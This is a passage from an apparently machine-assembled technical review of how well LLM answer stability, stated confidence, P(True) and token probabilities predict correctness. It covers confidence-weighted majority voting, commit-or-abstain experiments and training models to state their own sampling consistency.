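The chance level accounts for how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong, so a shared tendency to choose D less often cannot produce the difference. The difference is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The shared errors were also stable, with average stability of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models.

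All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions. On one of these, the answer key lists B and every model chose D, so the key may be wrong. Shared errors can come from similar training data, from an option that would mislead anyone, or from a faulty question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines many more models and finds substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially between accurate models. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no direct link between the models.

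Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, compared two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. The models shared 159 stable errors, 3.5 times as many as expected if they failed independently. This is weaker evidence of a common bias than Ding's test, because differences in question difficulty can also produce shared errors. Suppose each model independently fails half of the hardest 10% of questions and none of the rest. Each has an error rate of 5%, so multiplying their error rates predicts shared failures on 0.25% of all questions. The actual rate would be 2.5%, ten times as high, without any common bias.

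### Both signals on fifty questions

Ding compared stability with stated confidence in a small test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Stated confidence was the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100. The test also included P(True), the probability that the model gave to the word "True" when it judged its own majority answer, and a fourth score that averaged the ranks from the other signals.

| Signal | Questions scored | Rank correlation with correctness (95% interval) | ECE |
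|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.39 |
| Average of ranks | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.13 |

The difference between 0.31 and 0.21 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions, which Ding considers a favourable subset. This may be why stated confidence had the lowest error rate when averaged over different proportions of accepted answers, at 0.30 compared with 0.44 for stability. On AIME the software could read a stated confidence for only three of 50, so that test provides almost no evidence about stated confidence.

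The combined score had the lowest ECE, but it ranked the answers no better than stability did.

### Are newer models more saturated?

GPT-4.1 was about 15 months old when Ding's paper appeared in July 2026, and newer models give stable answers more often. In Ding's Claude test, Opus 4.7 had a mean stability of 0.94 and reached 0.8 on 88% of the questions, but it got only 58% right. Sonnet 4.6 got 63% right. The rank correlation between stability and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet. Stability can therefore still help separate a newer model's right answers from its wrong ones, although the intervals for both correlations are wide. Vals AI lists these two models at 90% and 86% on GPQA with step-by-step prompts, so Ding's results probably understate what they can do.

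Zhang and colleagues measured stability across different versions of a question, such as paraphrases, translations and shuffled options, instead of identical repeats. About 90% of their stability scores were at least 0.8. By contrast, the two small, older models in Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) seldom gave stable answers across 64 samples per GPQA question. The table counts an answer as stable at 0.8 or above, or at 0.75 or above for Bahuguna's two models. The last column is calculated from the published counts and shares.

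| Model and questions | Right | Stable | Stable answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that were stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 31% | 18% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 37% | 30% | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA | 52% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 58% | 88% | 36% | 75% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 90% | 6% | 60% |

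The two small models show that stable answers can be unreliable even without saturation. Llama's stable answers were right slightly less often than its unstable ones. The newest models' stable answers are usually right, but most of their errors are also stable, so checking only the unstable answers would miss most of the errors. In the finance test, 58% of the errors had the highest possible stability, which limits stability's AUROC to about 0.71. Stability was still informative in that test, because 34% of the unstable answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the stable ones.

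Ku also sampled each law school admission question five times. The six large models gave the same answer every time on 89% to 95% of the questions, compared with 35% and 45% for the two small ones. Ku reports that when a large model missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. For GPT-5, this can be true only of the questions that the majority vote also got wrong, because its first answer was wrong on about 28 questions and the majority was right on 18 of those. Checking stability could have flagged those 18 first answers, but it may do little to identify the roughly ten majority answers that were still wrong.

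The strongest models now make too few errors on GPQA to settle whether stability predicts correctness. Vals AI stopped running it on new models because scores had levelled off near the top, with the best at 95.45%, or about nine errors in 198 questions. If such a model gave unanimous answers to 90% of the questions and all nine errors were among them, only 5% of its unanimous answers would be wrong. But stability would have an AUROC of about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, because every unstable answer would be right.

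## Choosing questions to trust and choosing among answers to one question

"Predicting correctness" can mean two tasks. One is to tell which questions a model gets right, so a developer can decide whether to show an answer. The other is to tell which of several answers to the same question is right, which matters when repeated attempts disagree. A score that does the first task very well can still be useless for the second.

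### SimpleQA's two calibration plots

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) published an early comparison of stated confidence and answer stability in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced the 4,326-question SimpleQA benchmark. They tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and the "mini" version of each. To assess stated confidence, they asked the models for a best guess with a confidence percentage, sorted the answers into 15 confidence intervals and plotted the accuracy in each. To assess stability, they asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and plotted the accuracy of the most frequent answer against its share of the 100 responses.

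Accuracy rose with both stated confidence and answer frequency. Stated confidence was consistently too high, while o1-preview's answer frequency roughly matched its accuracy. The larger model of each pair was better calibrated in both plots. All four models are now old, but *ConfidenceBench (2026)* finds that newer models are not always better calibrated. Several of the 15 models it tested on 200 questions had a worse Brier score than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

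SimpleQA may exaggerate overconfidence because of how OpenAI selected its questions. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses, mostly from GPT-4 models, was wrong. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each of 100 questions, states 75% confidence every time and gets 75 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if the writers filtered them with that model, they would keep only the 25 it gets wrong. Its accuracy would then be zero, while its stated confidence would still be 75%. The filter should affect o1-preview less than GPT-4o, because the writers did not use o1-preview's responses to select questions.

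Chance also inflates the share of the most frequent answer when the same samples are used to choose the answer and measure its share. If a model gives two answers equally often, the more frequent one in three samples has an average share of 75%, although its true share is 50%. With 100 samples the average is about 54%, so the effect on the SimpleQA plot is small. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), which applies both signals to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, avoids this bias by choosing the answer from 25 samples and measuring its share in another 25.

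Both SimpleQA plots concern choosing which questions to trust the model on. The frequency plot keeps only one answer per question, so it cannot show whether a rarer answer was correct.

### Pairs from the same question

When a study samples each question several times and pools all the answers, its AUROC mixes two kinds of pairs. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates them:

AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

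A_same is the AUROC over pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, A_diff is the AUROC over such pairs from different questions, and the two N's are the numbers of pairs of each kind. In a test of 200 questions, a wrong answer can be paired with right answers to its own question and to the 199 others, so about 99% of the pairs in the paper came from different questions.

For one score computed from token probabilities, A_same was 0.583, A_diff was 0.801 and the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Even a perfect A_same of 1 would have raised the pooled AUROC only to about 0.803.

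Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, proposed a separate measure for the second task:

within-question discrimination = (same-question pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence) / (all same-question pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

This measure is the same as A_same, except that its written definition counts ties as zero. The published results suggest that the team counted them as half. A yes-or-no confidence rating scored 52.2%. If ties had counted as zero, that score would mean the rating separated more than half of the pairs, yet it was the least useful method in the study.

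Taubenfeld and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that confidence can distinguish easy questions from hard ones without helping to choose among answers to one question. A model gets 95% of its attempts right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and it states exactly those numbers as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If there are equally many easy and hard questions, the pooled AUROC is about 0.95. But all attempts at one question get the same confidence, so the score cannot rank them.

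Real models show a milder version of this gap. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-14B. The same-question columns use only questions whose sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, and "answer frequency" is the share of samples that gave the answer being scored.

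| Dataset | Questions with mixed answers | Stated confidence, all pairs | Stated confidence, same question | Answer frequency, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 266 | 0.825 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.812 | 0.601 | 0.683 |
| NQ-Open | 361 | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.610 |

Stated confidence was much less useful for comparing answers to the same question, where answer frequency did better on all three datasets. The gap was larger for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, with scores of 0.544 for stated confidence and 0.669 for answer frequency over four datasets. Kim and Kang's score of 0.55 for supplied answers also came from comparing answers to the same question.

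### Confidence that is 20 points too high

Poor calibration need not harm the choice among answers. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 20 points above its accuracy, so that answers it gives with a confidence of 90 are right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.20. The model makes five attempts at the question of when the first Tour de France took place:

| Attempt | Answer | Stated confidence | Accuracy at that confidence |
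|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1904 | 40 | 20% |
| 2 | 1904 | 35 | 15% |
| 3 | 1903 | 90 | 70% |
| 4 | 1902 | 25 | 5% |
| 5 | 1904 | 30 | 10% |

The majority answer, 1904, is wrong, but the most confident attempt gives the correct answer, 1903. Subtracting 20 from every confidence score would fix the calibration without changing which answer is chosen, because the attempts would stay in the same order.

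The error does matter if a developer adds up the confidences for each answer. 1904 wins by 105 to 90 with the stated numbers, but 1903 wins by 70 to 45 with the corrected ones. Adding the same amount to every attempt's confidence favours the answer with more attempts, so overconfidence makes a simple weighted vote more likely to pick the most common answer.

### Why stability cannot choose a minority answer

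The stability of these five attempts is 0.6. This value applies to the question as a whole and is the same for every attempt, so a developer can use it to flag the question as doubtful but not to pick 1903 over the other answers.

Scoring each answer by its own frequency breaks the tie, with 0.6 for 1904 and 0.2 each for 1903 and 1902. But choosing the most frequent answer is just majority voting. More samples help only if they change which answer is most common. To rank a minority answer first, a developer needs other information about the individual attempts.

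Stability can still help in deciding which questions to trust a model on. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested agents, models that take a series of actions, such as searches, before answering. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, although the agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The paper's explanation is that an early wrong action can lead every run to the same wrong answer.

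### Votes weighted by confidence

Taubenfeld and colleagues combined the number of votes with the confidence in each. If attempt i has confidence cᵢ,

weight of attempt i = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(cⱼ/T)

and the answer whose attempts have the largest total weight wins. T is a setting for the vote, separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T gives all attempts nearly equal weight, which is majority voting. A T close to zero gives almost all the weight to the most confident attempt.

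In the Tour de France example, with confidences written as 0.90, 0.40 and so on and T = 0.2, 1903 gets 81% of the weight and 1904 gets 16%. Correcting the overconfidence by subtracting 0.20 from every confidence changes neither figure, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A constant error therefore doesn't affect this rule, though it can change the result of simply adding confidences. T must still suit the scores, because at T = 1 the weights are so similar that 1904 wins.

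The team tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets and two broader sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. They sampled 30 responses per question and simulated smaller samples by drawing from those 30. They chose T for each model and confidence method using 10% of the questions.

The table shows how many responses plain majority voting needed, on average, to match the accuracy of a weighted vote over ten. ECE is measured after temperature scaling.

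| Confidence method | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Responses needed to match ten | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rating | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 | 10% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 | 46% |

Ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by samples saved, though with only four methods a random order would match one time in 24. Calibration did not reliably predict the savings in either direction. The best-calibrated method discriminated worst within questions and saved the fewest samples, but P(True), which had the second-best ECE, ranked first on both measures. The worst-calibrated method ranked second on both.

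The savings look large partly because majority voting improves slowly with more samples, so it can need many extra samples to match a small gain in accuracy. With ten responses for each method, P(True) weighting raised accuracy over majority voting by only 1.1% in relative terms, and weighting by the 0 to 100 rating raised it by only 0.4%. Without exponential weighting, the saving fell from 46% to 32% for P(True) and from 30% to 20% for the 0 to 100 rating.

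### Later tests of weighted voting

Althoubi found no reliable gain from weighting votes. The study compared seven weighted methods with plain majority voting on eight models and five datasets, using eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting could have added at most about 0.9 percentage points overall.

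The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Althoubi's datasets had 83 to 500 questions each, which makes gains of around 1% hard to detect, whereas three of the four datasets used by Taubenfeld and colleagues had about 5,000 each. Althoubi's signals also did not include a stated percentage, so the negative result is not direct evidence against using one.

How well P(True) works may also depend on the model. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) found that P(True) had a pooled AUROC of 0.47 with Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than guessing. The quarter of answers with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. The model is very small, and the pooled score mostly reflects how well P(True) identifies which questions to trust, but P(True) is a poor basis for weighting votes here.

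Training can change how useful a model's confidences are even when accuracy stays the same. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two training methods produced models with nearly identical accuracy on a single attempt, but one model gained consistently more from a confidence-weighted vote.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weighting GPT-4.1 nano's answers by stated confidence worked better than a plain majority vote. The test used 16 samples per item on eight classification tasks, and ratings from 0 to 10 worked better as weights than three verbal labels. However, the prompt for the majority vote did not ask for confidence, so the two votes used different sets of answers, and some of the gain may come from the change of prompt.

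Xi and colleagues found the reverse of the Tour de France example in a model whose confidence was well calibrated but a poor way to choose among answers. They trained a simple classifier to estimate correctness from Qwen3-14B's activations, then trained the model to state those estimates as its confidence. On TriviaQA, this stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 and a pooled AUROC of 0.928. With 16 samples per question, the most confident answer was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the majority answer and 79.1% for a weighted vote. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 87.2% of the questions, so all three methods missed most of the possible gain.

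### Search agents and rare right answers

Picking the most confident attempt works better on some hard search tasks. OpenAI's BrowseComp (April 2025) consists of questions that an agent has to answer by browsing the web. OpenAI used it to measure the calibration of stated confidence and to compare three ways of choosing among many attempts: the majority answer, a vote weighted by confidence, and the most confident attempt. Some later work picks the most confident attempt by default, including *AgentFugue* (2026), a system that runs several agents on the same task.

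*LoHoSearch* (2026) repeated the comparison on a new set of search questions, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted 16 times each. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time. Picking the most confident attempt raised this to 24.6%, more than either kind of vote did. At least one of the 16 attempts was right on 38.3% of the questions.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested five recent open models on BrowseComp questions, with eight attempts per question. After each attempt, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and weighted that attempt's vote by the rating.

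| Model | Single attempt | Majority | Weighted by stated confidence | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 41.2% | 52.0% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 30.0% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 37.1% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 59.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.0% | 52.8% | 60.4% | 73.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.8% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 92.6% |

On one benchmark, weighting votes by stated confidence helped all five models, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The gains for individual models are uncertain. Kimi's percentages imply a sample of only about 53 questions, so its 7.6-point gain amounts to four questions. On the study's three other benchmarks, the average changes were smaller, at +1.7, +0.6 and −0.8 points. Weighting did better than a plain majority vote in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in six.

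Differences in how often attempts succeed may explain much of this variation. In the LoHoSearch test, only about a quarter of the attempts were right on questions that the model solved at least once (9.3/38.3). At that rate, the right answer is often in the minority, and a vote discards it. The corresponding share was 48% to 63% in Kook and colleagues' BrowseComp test, 86% to 92% on FRAMES, where weighting lowered accuracy, and 86% for Xi and colleagues' trained model on TriviaQA. When most attempts at a solvable question succeed, a majority vote is hard to improve on. Confidence may also be more informative on search questions, because an agent that has found a page matching every clue has better grounds for confidence than one that found no such page.

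Agents can be badly overconfident on such tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) came with a stated confidence above 80. A user who relied on stated confidence alone would accept most of those errors. Stated confidence could still help the user choose among several attempts at the same question if, for example, right attempts tend to get 95 and wrong ones 85.

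How confidence is measured also matters. Kook and colleagues tried weighting the votes by a score based on token probabilities, which helped less than weighting by stated confidence for all five models on BrowseComp. They found that agents copy most of their text from the pages they retrieve, and that copied words get high probabilities whether or not the page is relevant. Attempts at the same question therefore get similar scores. In a separate test with Tongyi-DeepResearch, the attempt with the highest token-based score out of eight was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the plain majority. Choosing from only four attempts gave 61.5%, so the extra attempts didn't help.

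## What stated confidence responds to besides correctness

Studies of stated confidence usually test only whether it predicts correct answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind also tested whether it predicts the model's later decision to give its answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than correctness, so it may partly reflect something other than the chance of being right.

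### Commit or abstain

The design comes from experiments on confidence in animals. In one of them, a rodent identifies the stronger odour in a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. The version for language models has three steps, each in its own request:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The model sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be right, using one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Models that answered without reasoning also gave a number from 0 to 100.
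3. The model sees the question and its answer once more and either commits, which shows the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains.

The confidence request did not mention the decision. The standard decision prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. A neutral version omitted both.

Four models answered, without reasoning, four-option multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and ten-option questions from the science and technology parts of MMLU-Pro. The table gives AUROCs for the labels and for token probability, here the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. For the decision to commit to an answer or withhold it, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen withheld one.

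| Model and questions | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
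| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did in every row, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. The AUROCs for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 across the labels and numbers, excluding one case where Gemma 4 stated 100 almost every time. The labels predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in every row, and the numbers did so in six of the seven remaining cases, all except Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro. Token probability predicted the decision and correctness about equally well in most rows, but it predicted the decision better for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

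Kumaran ran the same test on four reasoning models and added expert-level questions from SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.96 for the decision and 0.77 for correctness.

Across all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the average gap was 0.16. The combinations are not independent, because 30 of them come from only eight pairs of model and question set, each tested with two prompts and two formats. The gap did not depend on the cautious prompt. When GPT-4o was given the neutral prompt instead, the share of SimpleQA answers it withheld fell from 72% to 35%, and the gap for its labels rose from 0.12 to 0.18.

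GPT-4o's decisions about which answers to withhold were only moderately good. With the cautious prompt, it withheld 85% of its wrong SimpleQA answers but also 65% of its right ones. The answers it gave were right about 80% of the time, compared with 64% when the withheld answers are included.

### Why a threshold creates a gap

A gap like this can appear even when stated confidence measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a model's stated confidence is the exact probability p that its answer is right, and the model commits whenever p is above 0.5. Confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It cannot predict correctness perfectly, because an answer with p = 0.8 is still wrong one time in five. If p varies evenly between 0 and 1,

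AUROC for correctness = ∫ 2p × (2p − p²) dp = 5/6, or about 0.83

where 2p is the density of p among right answers and 2p − p² is the share of wrong answers with a lower p. The gap is 0.17, slightly more than the average in the study, although this model's confidence is ideal.

Kumaran recognized this problem and tried to solve it by removing the part of stated confidence that it shares with token probability. A linear regression predicts each stated confidence from the token probability, and the analysis keeps only the difference:

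residual = stated confidence − (a + b × token probability)

For example, if answers with a token probability of 0.6 have an average stated confidence of 0.80, one of those answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 has a residual of 0.10. If stated confidence is only a noisy version of the evidence in token probability, the residuals are noise and should predict neither correctness nor the decision.

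The label residuals predicted the decision in all eight pairs of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but their median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. When the reverse analysis removed from token probability what it shares with the labels, the remainder still predicted both correctness (AUROC 0.69) and the decision (0.63).

The residuals kept widely different shares of the labels' above-chance ability to predict each model's decisions. On SimpleQA, the share was 90% for Gemma 4 but only 17% for GPT-4o. So most of the information about GPT-4o's decisions in its labels was also in its token probabilities.

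Two features of the analysis weaken the conclusion. First, it assumes that noise in stated confidence has no effect on the decision. This is doubtful because the confidence and decision requests begin with the same text, and a quirk in how the model processes that text could affect both replies. The residuals would then predict the decision but not correctness, as observed. Stated confidence would still reflect something unrelated to correctness, but not necessarily a separate tendency to commit.

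The other weakness is that tied ratings lower the residuals' AUROC for correctness. Gemma 4 stated 100 in 98.6% of its usable numerical replies on MMLU-Pro. Subtracting a multiple of token probability from a nearly constant number ranks the answers in reverse order of token probability, so the residuals' AUROC for correctness was 0.22, about one minus the 0.80 for token probability. The same happens to a lesser degree whenever many answers share a label. Kumaran treats values below 0.5 as evidence that the residuals contain no further information about correctness, but some of those values may result from ties. Ties also lower the AUROC for the decision, so they cannot explain why it stayed at 0.64.

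The link between stated confidence and decisions may be much weaker in small models. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often chose to pass after stating a confidence of 90 or more.

### The decision in Gemma's activations

For the two Gemma models, Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the internal activations just after the answer, before the decision prompt. In Gemma 4, one classifier predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared only once the model had an answer to evaluate.

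To test for a causal effect, Kumaran compared activations from answers with high and low stated confidence and removed the part of the difference related to token probability. Pushing Gemma 4's activations in the low-confidence direction made it abstain more often. Pushing them in the high-confidence direction had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained only 15% of the time without intervention. Pushing them along a direction specific to token probability also changed whether the model abstained, so its decisions do not depend only on whatever produces its stated confidence. The test used 200 questions and one model.

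### From token probability to stability

Kumaran did not measure answer stability. The study's closest measure is a difficulty score, the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got a question right, which requires the answer key. But when a model answers with a single token and no reasoning, stability estimates the answer's unscaled token probability, since that is the share of samples that would give the answer at temperature 1. Entropy-based measures start from the same probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

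The results for the four models without reasoning therefore suggest that stability could also rank their answers better than stated confidence does. This advantage might disappear with few samples, however, because the models' original option probabilities were far too extreme. Kumaran had to use scaling temperatures of 3.4 to 7.8 to calibrate them. Suppose the chosen option has a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.9999 on another, with the rest on a single alternative. Scaling with a temperature of 4 separates these clearly, into 0.76 and 0.91. But ten samples at temperature 1 would be unanimous about 90% of the time on the first question and 99.9% on the second, so both would usually have a stability of 1.

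For a model that reasons before answering, the relation changes. Each sample has its own chain of thought z, and the overall probability of an answer is an average over the possible chains:

P(answer) = Σ P(z) × P(answer | z)

Repeated sampling, as in the tests by Del and colleagues, estimates the left side. The token probability at the end of one chain is only the last factor. If seven of ten chains lead to A and three to B, the stability is 0.7, but the token probability of each chain's answer may be above 0.99.

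To reduce this problem, Kumaran usually cut each chain off at 95% of its length and measured the option probabilities there, but on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro these already averaged above 0.99. Token probabilities were available in seven of the 16 combinations, and stated confidence ranked right answers better in four of those seven. Xi and colleagues found a more consistent lead for stated confidence in two smaller reasoning models. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.636 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. For Ministral-3-8B, the scores were 0.669 and 0.569. These results show a weakness of token probability after reasoning, but they provide little evidence about how stated confidence compares with stability.

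### The same answer from the model or the user

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, either in the model's reply or in the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

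The team tested GPT-5.2 and six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Confidence format | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.076 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.112 |
| Seven verbal labels | +0.268 | +0.222 |

All but one of these differences are larger than any average change Meyer and colleagues found from rewording the confidence question. The effect of apparent authorship also appeared on questions without answer options. In the open models, it raised stated percentages by 0.101 on GSM8K arithmetic, 0.080 on TruthfulQA and 0.165 on MMLU questions with the options removed.

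Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat having given an answer as evidence for it. However, one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The researchers also inserted most of the answers into the model's replies themselves, so the experiment tests apparent rather than actual authorship.

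*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) supports the explanation with a different experiment. A model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick with it, but this tendency almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The psychiatry test by Hanss and colleagues listed the model's own earlier answers in the prompt, so a similar effect may have increased the agreement they measured.

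Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. In their main test, this lowered the ECE of the open models' stated percentages by 0.179 on average, almost exactly as much as it lowered average confidence. Because three of the four options were always wrong, a general reduction in confidence would have the same effect without helping to tell right options from wrong ones. They did not report AUROC, and saw no clear separation between confidence in right and wrong options. The improvement in ECE should be smaller when a developer asks only about the answer the model chose, because that answer is right more than a quarter of the time.

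### Training a model to state its stability

If answer stability predicts correctness well but requires many samples to measure, a developer might try to train the model to state it in a single reply. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the model gave nearly all its trivia answers very high confidence, and its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its majority answers together with these targets.

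The pre-registered plan used only questions whose majority answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. On those questions, the share of right samples equals the stability. But the model answered 963 of the 1,107 remaining questions correctly in all ten samples, so 87% of the training examples had a target of 95%. The model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. On 1,000 new trivia questions, its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. This result ended the experiment under the rules fixed in advance.

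In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli restored the other 893 questions. This gave the model examples of low confidence but changed what the targets measured. A wrong answer repeated ten times has a stability of 1, but its target here was 5%. The model was now learning to state its accuracy over ten samples, and setting those targets requires an answer key.

The AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from the entropy of the untrained model's first token. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But the trained model almost always stated one of two confidence values. It stated 95% on 498 questions and got 77.1% of them right, and it stated 5% on 494 questions and got 22.3% of them right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18.

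Accuracy was again about 7.5 percentage points lower than before training. It fell as much when all the majority answers in the training data were right, so the false answers probably did not cause the drop. The result comes from one small model and one training run.

Cacioli also reports that the repaired model's accuracy on 498 MMLU questions rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. AUROC on these questions rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Training on trivia is unlikely to have raised accuracy that much. The gain may partly reflect a change in the format of the model's replies and Cacioli's use of a different program to read them. The control model can't be used to test this, because the program could read only 66 of its replies.

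Xi and colleagues trained reasoning models to state their answer stability as their confidence. They sampled 20 answers per TriviaQA question, replaced the confidence stated in each response with the share of samples that gave the same answer, and trained a base model on 10,000 of the edited responses. Other versions used the share of samples that were correct or the estimates of the classifier that reads the model's activations. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on new TriviaQA questions and the average over three other sets of factual questions.

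| Training target | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Stability | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Share of right samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Classifier's estimates | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

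Training on stability improved calibration and ranking without reducing accuracy. It worked about as well as training on the share of correct samples, which, unlike stability, requires an answer key. For Ministral-3-8B, stability gave a clearly lower ECE than the share of correct samples (0.052 against 0.123 on TriviaQA) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.809 against 0.826). The version trained on the model's own stated confidence barely differed from the original, so the new targets caused the improvement.

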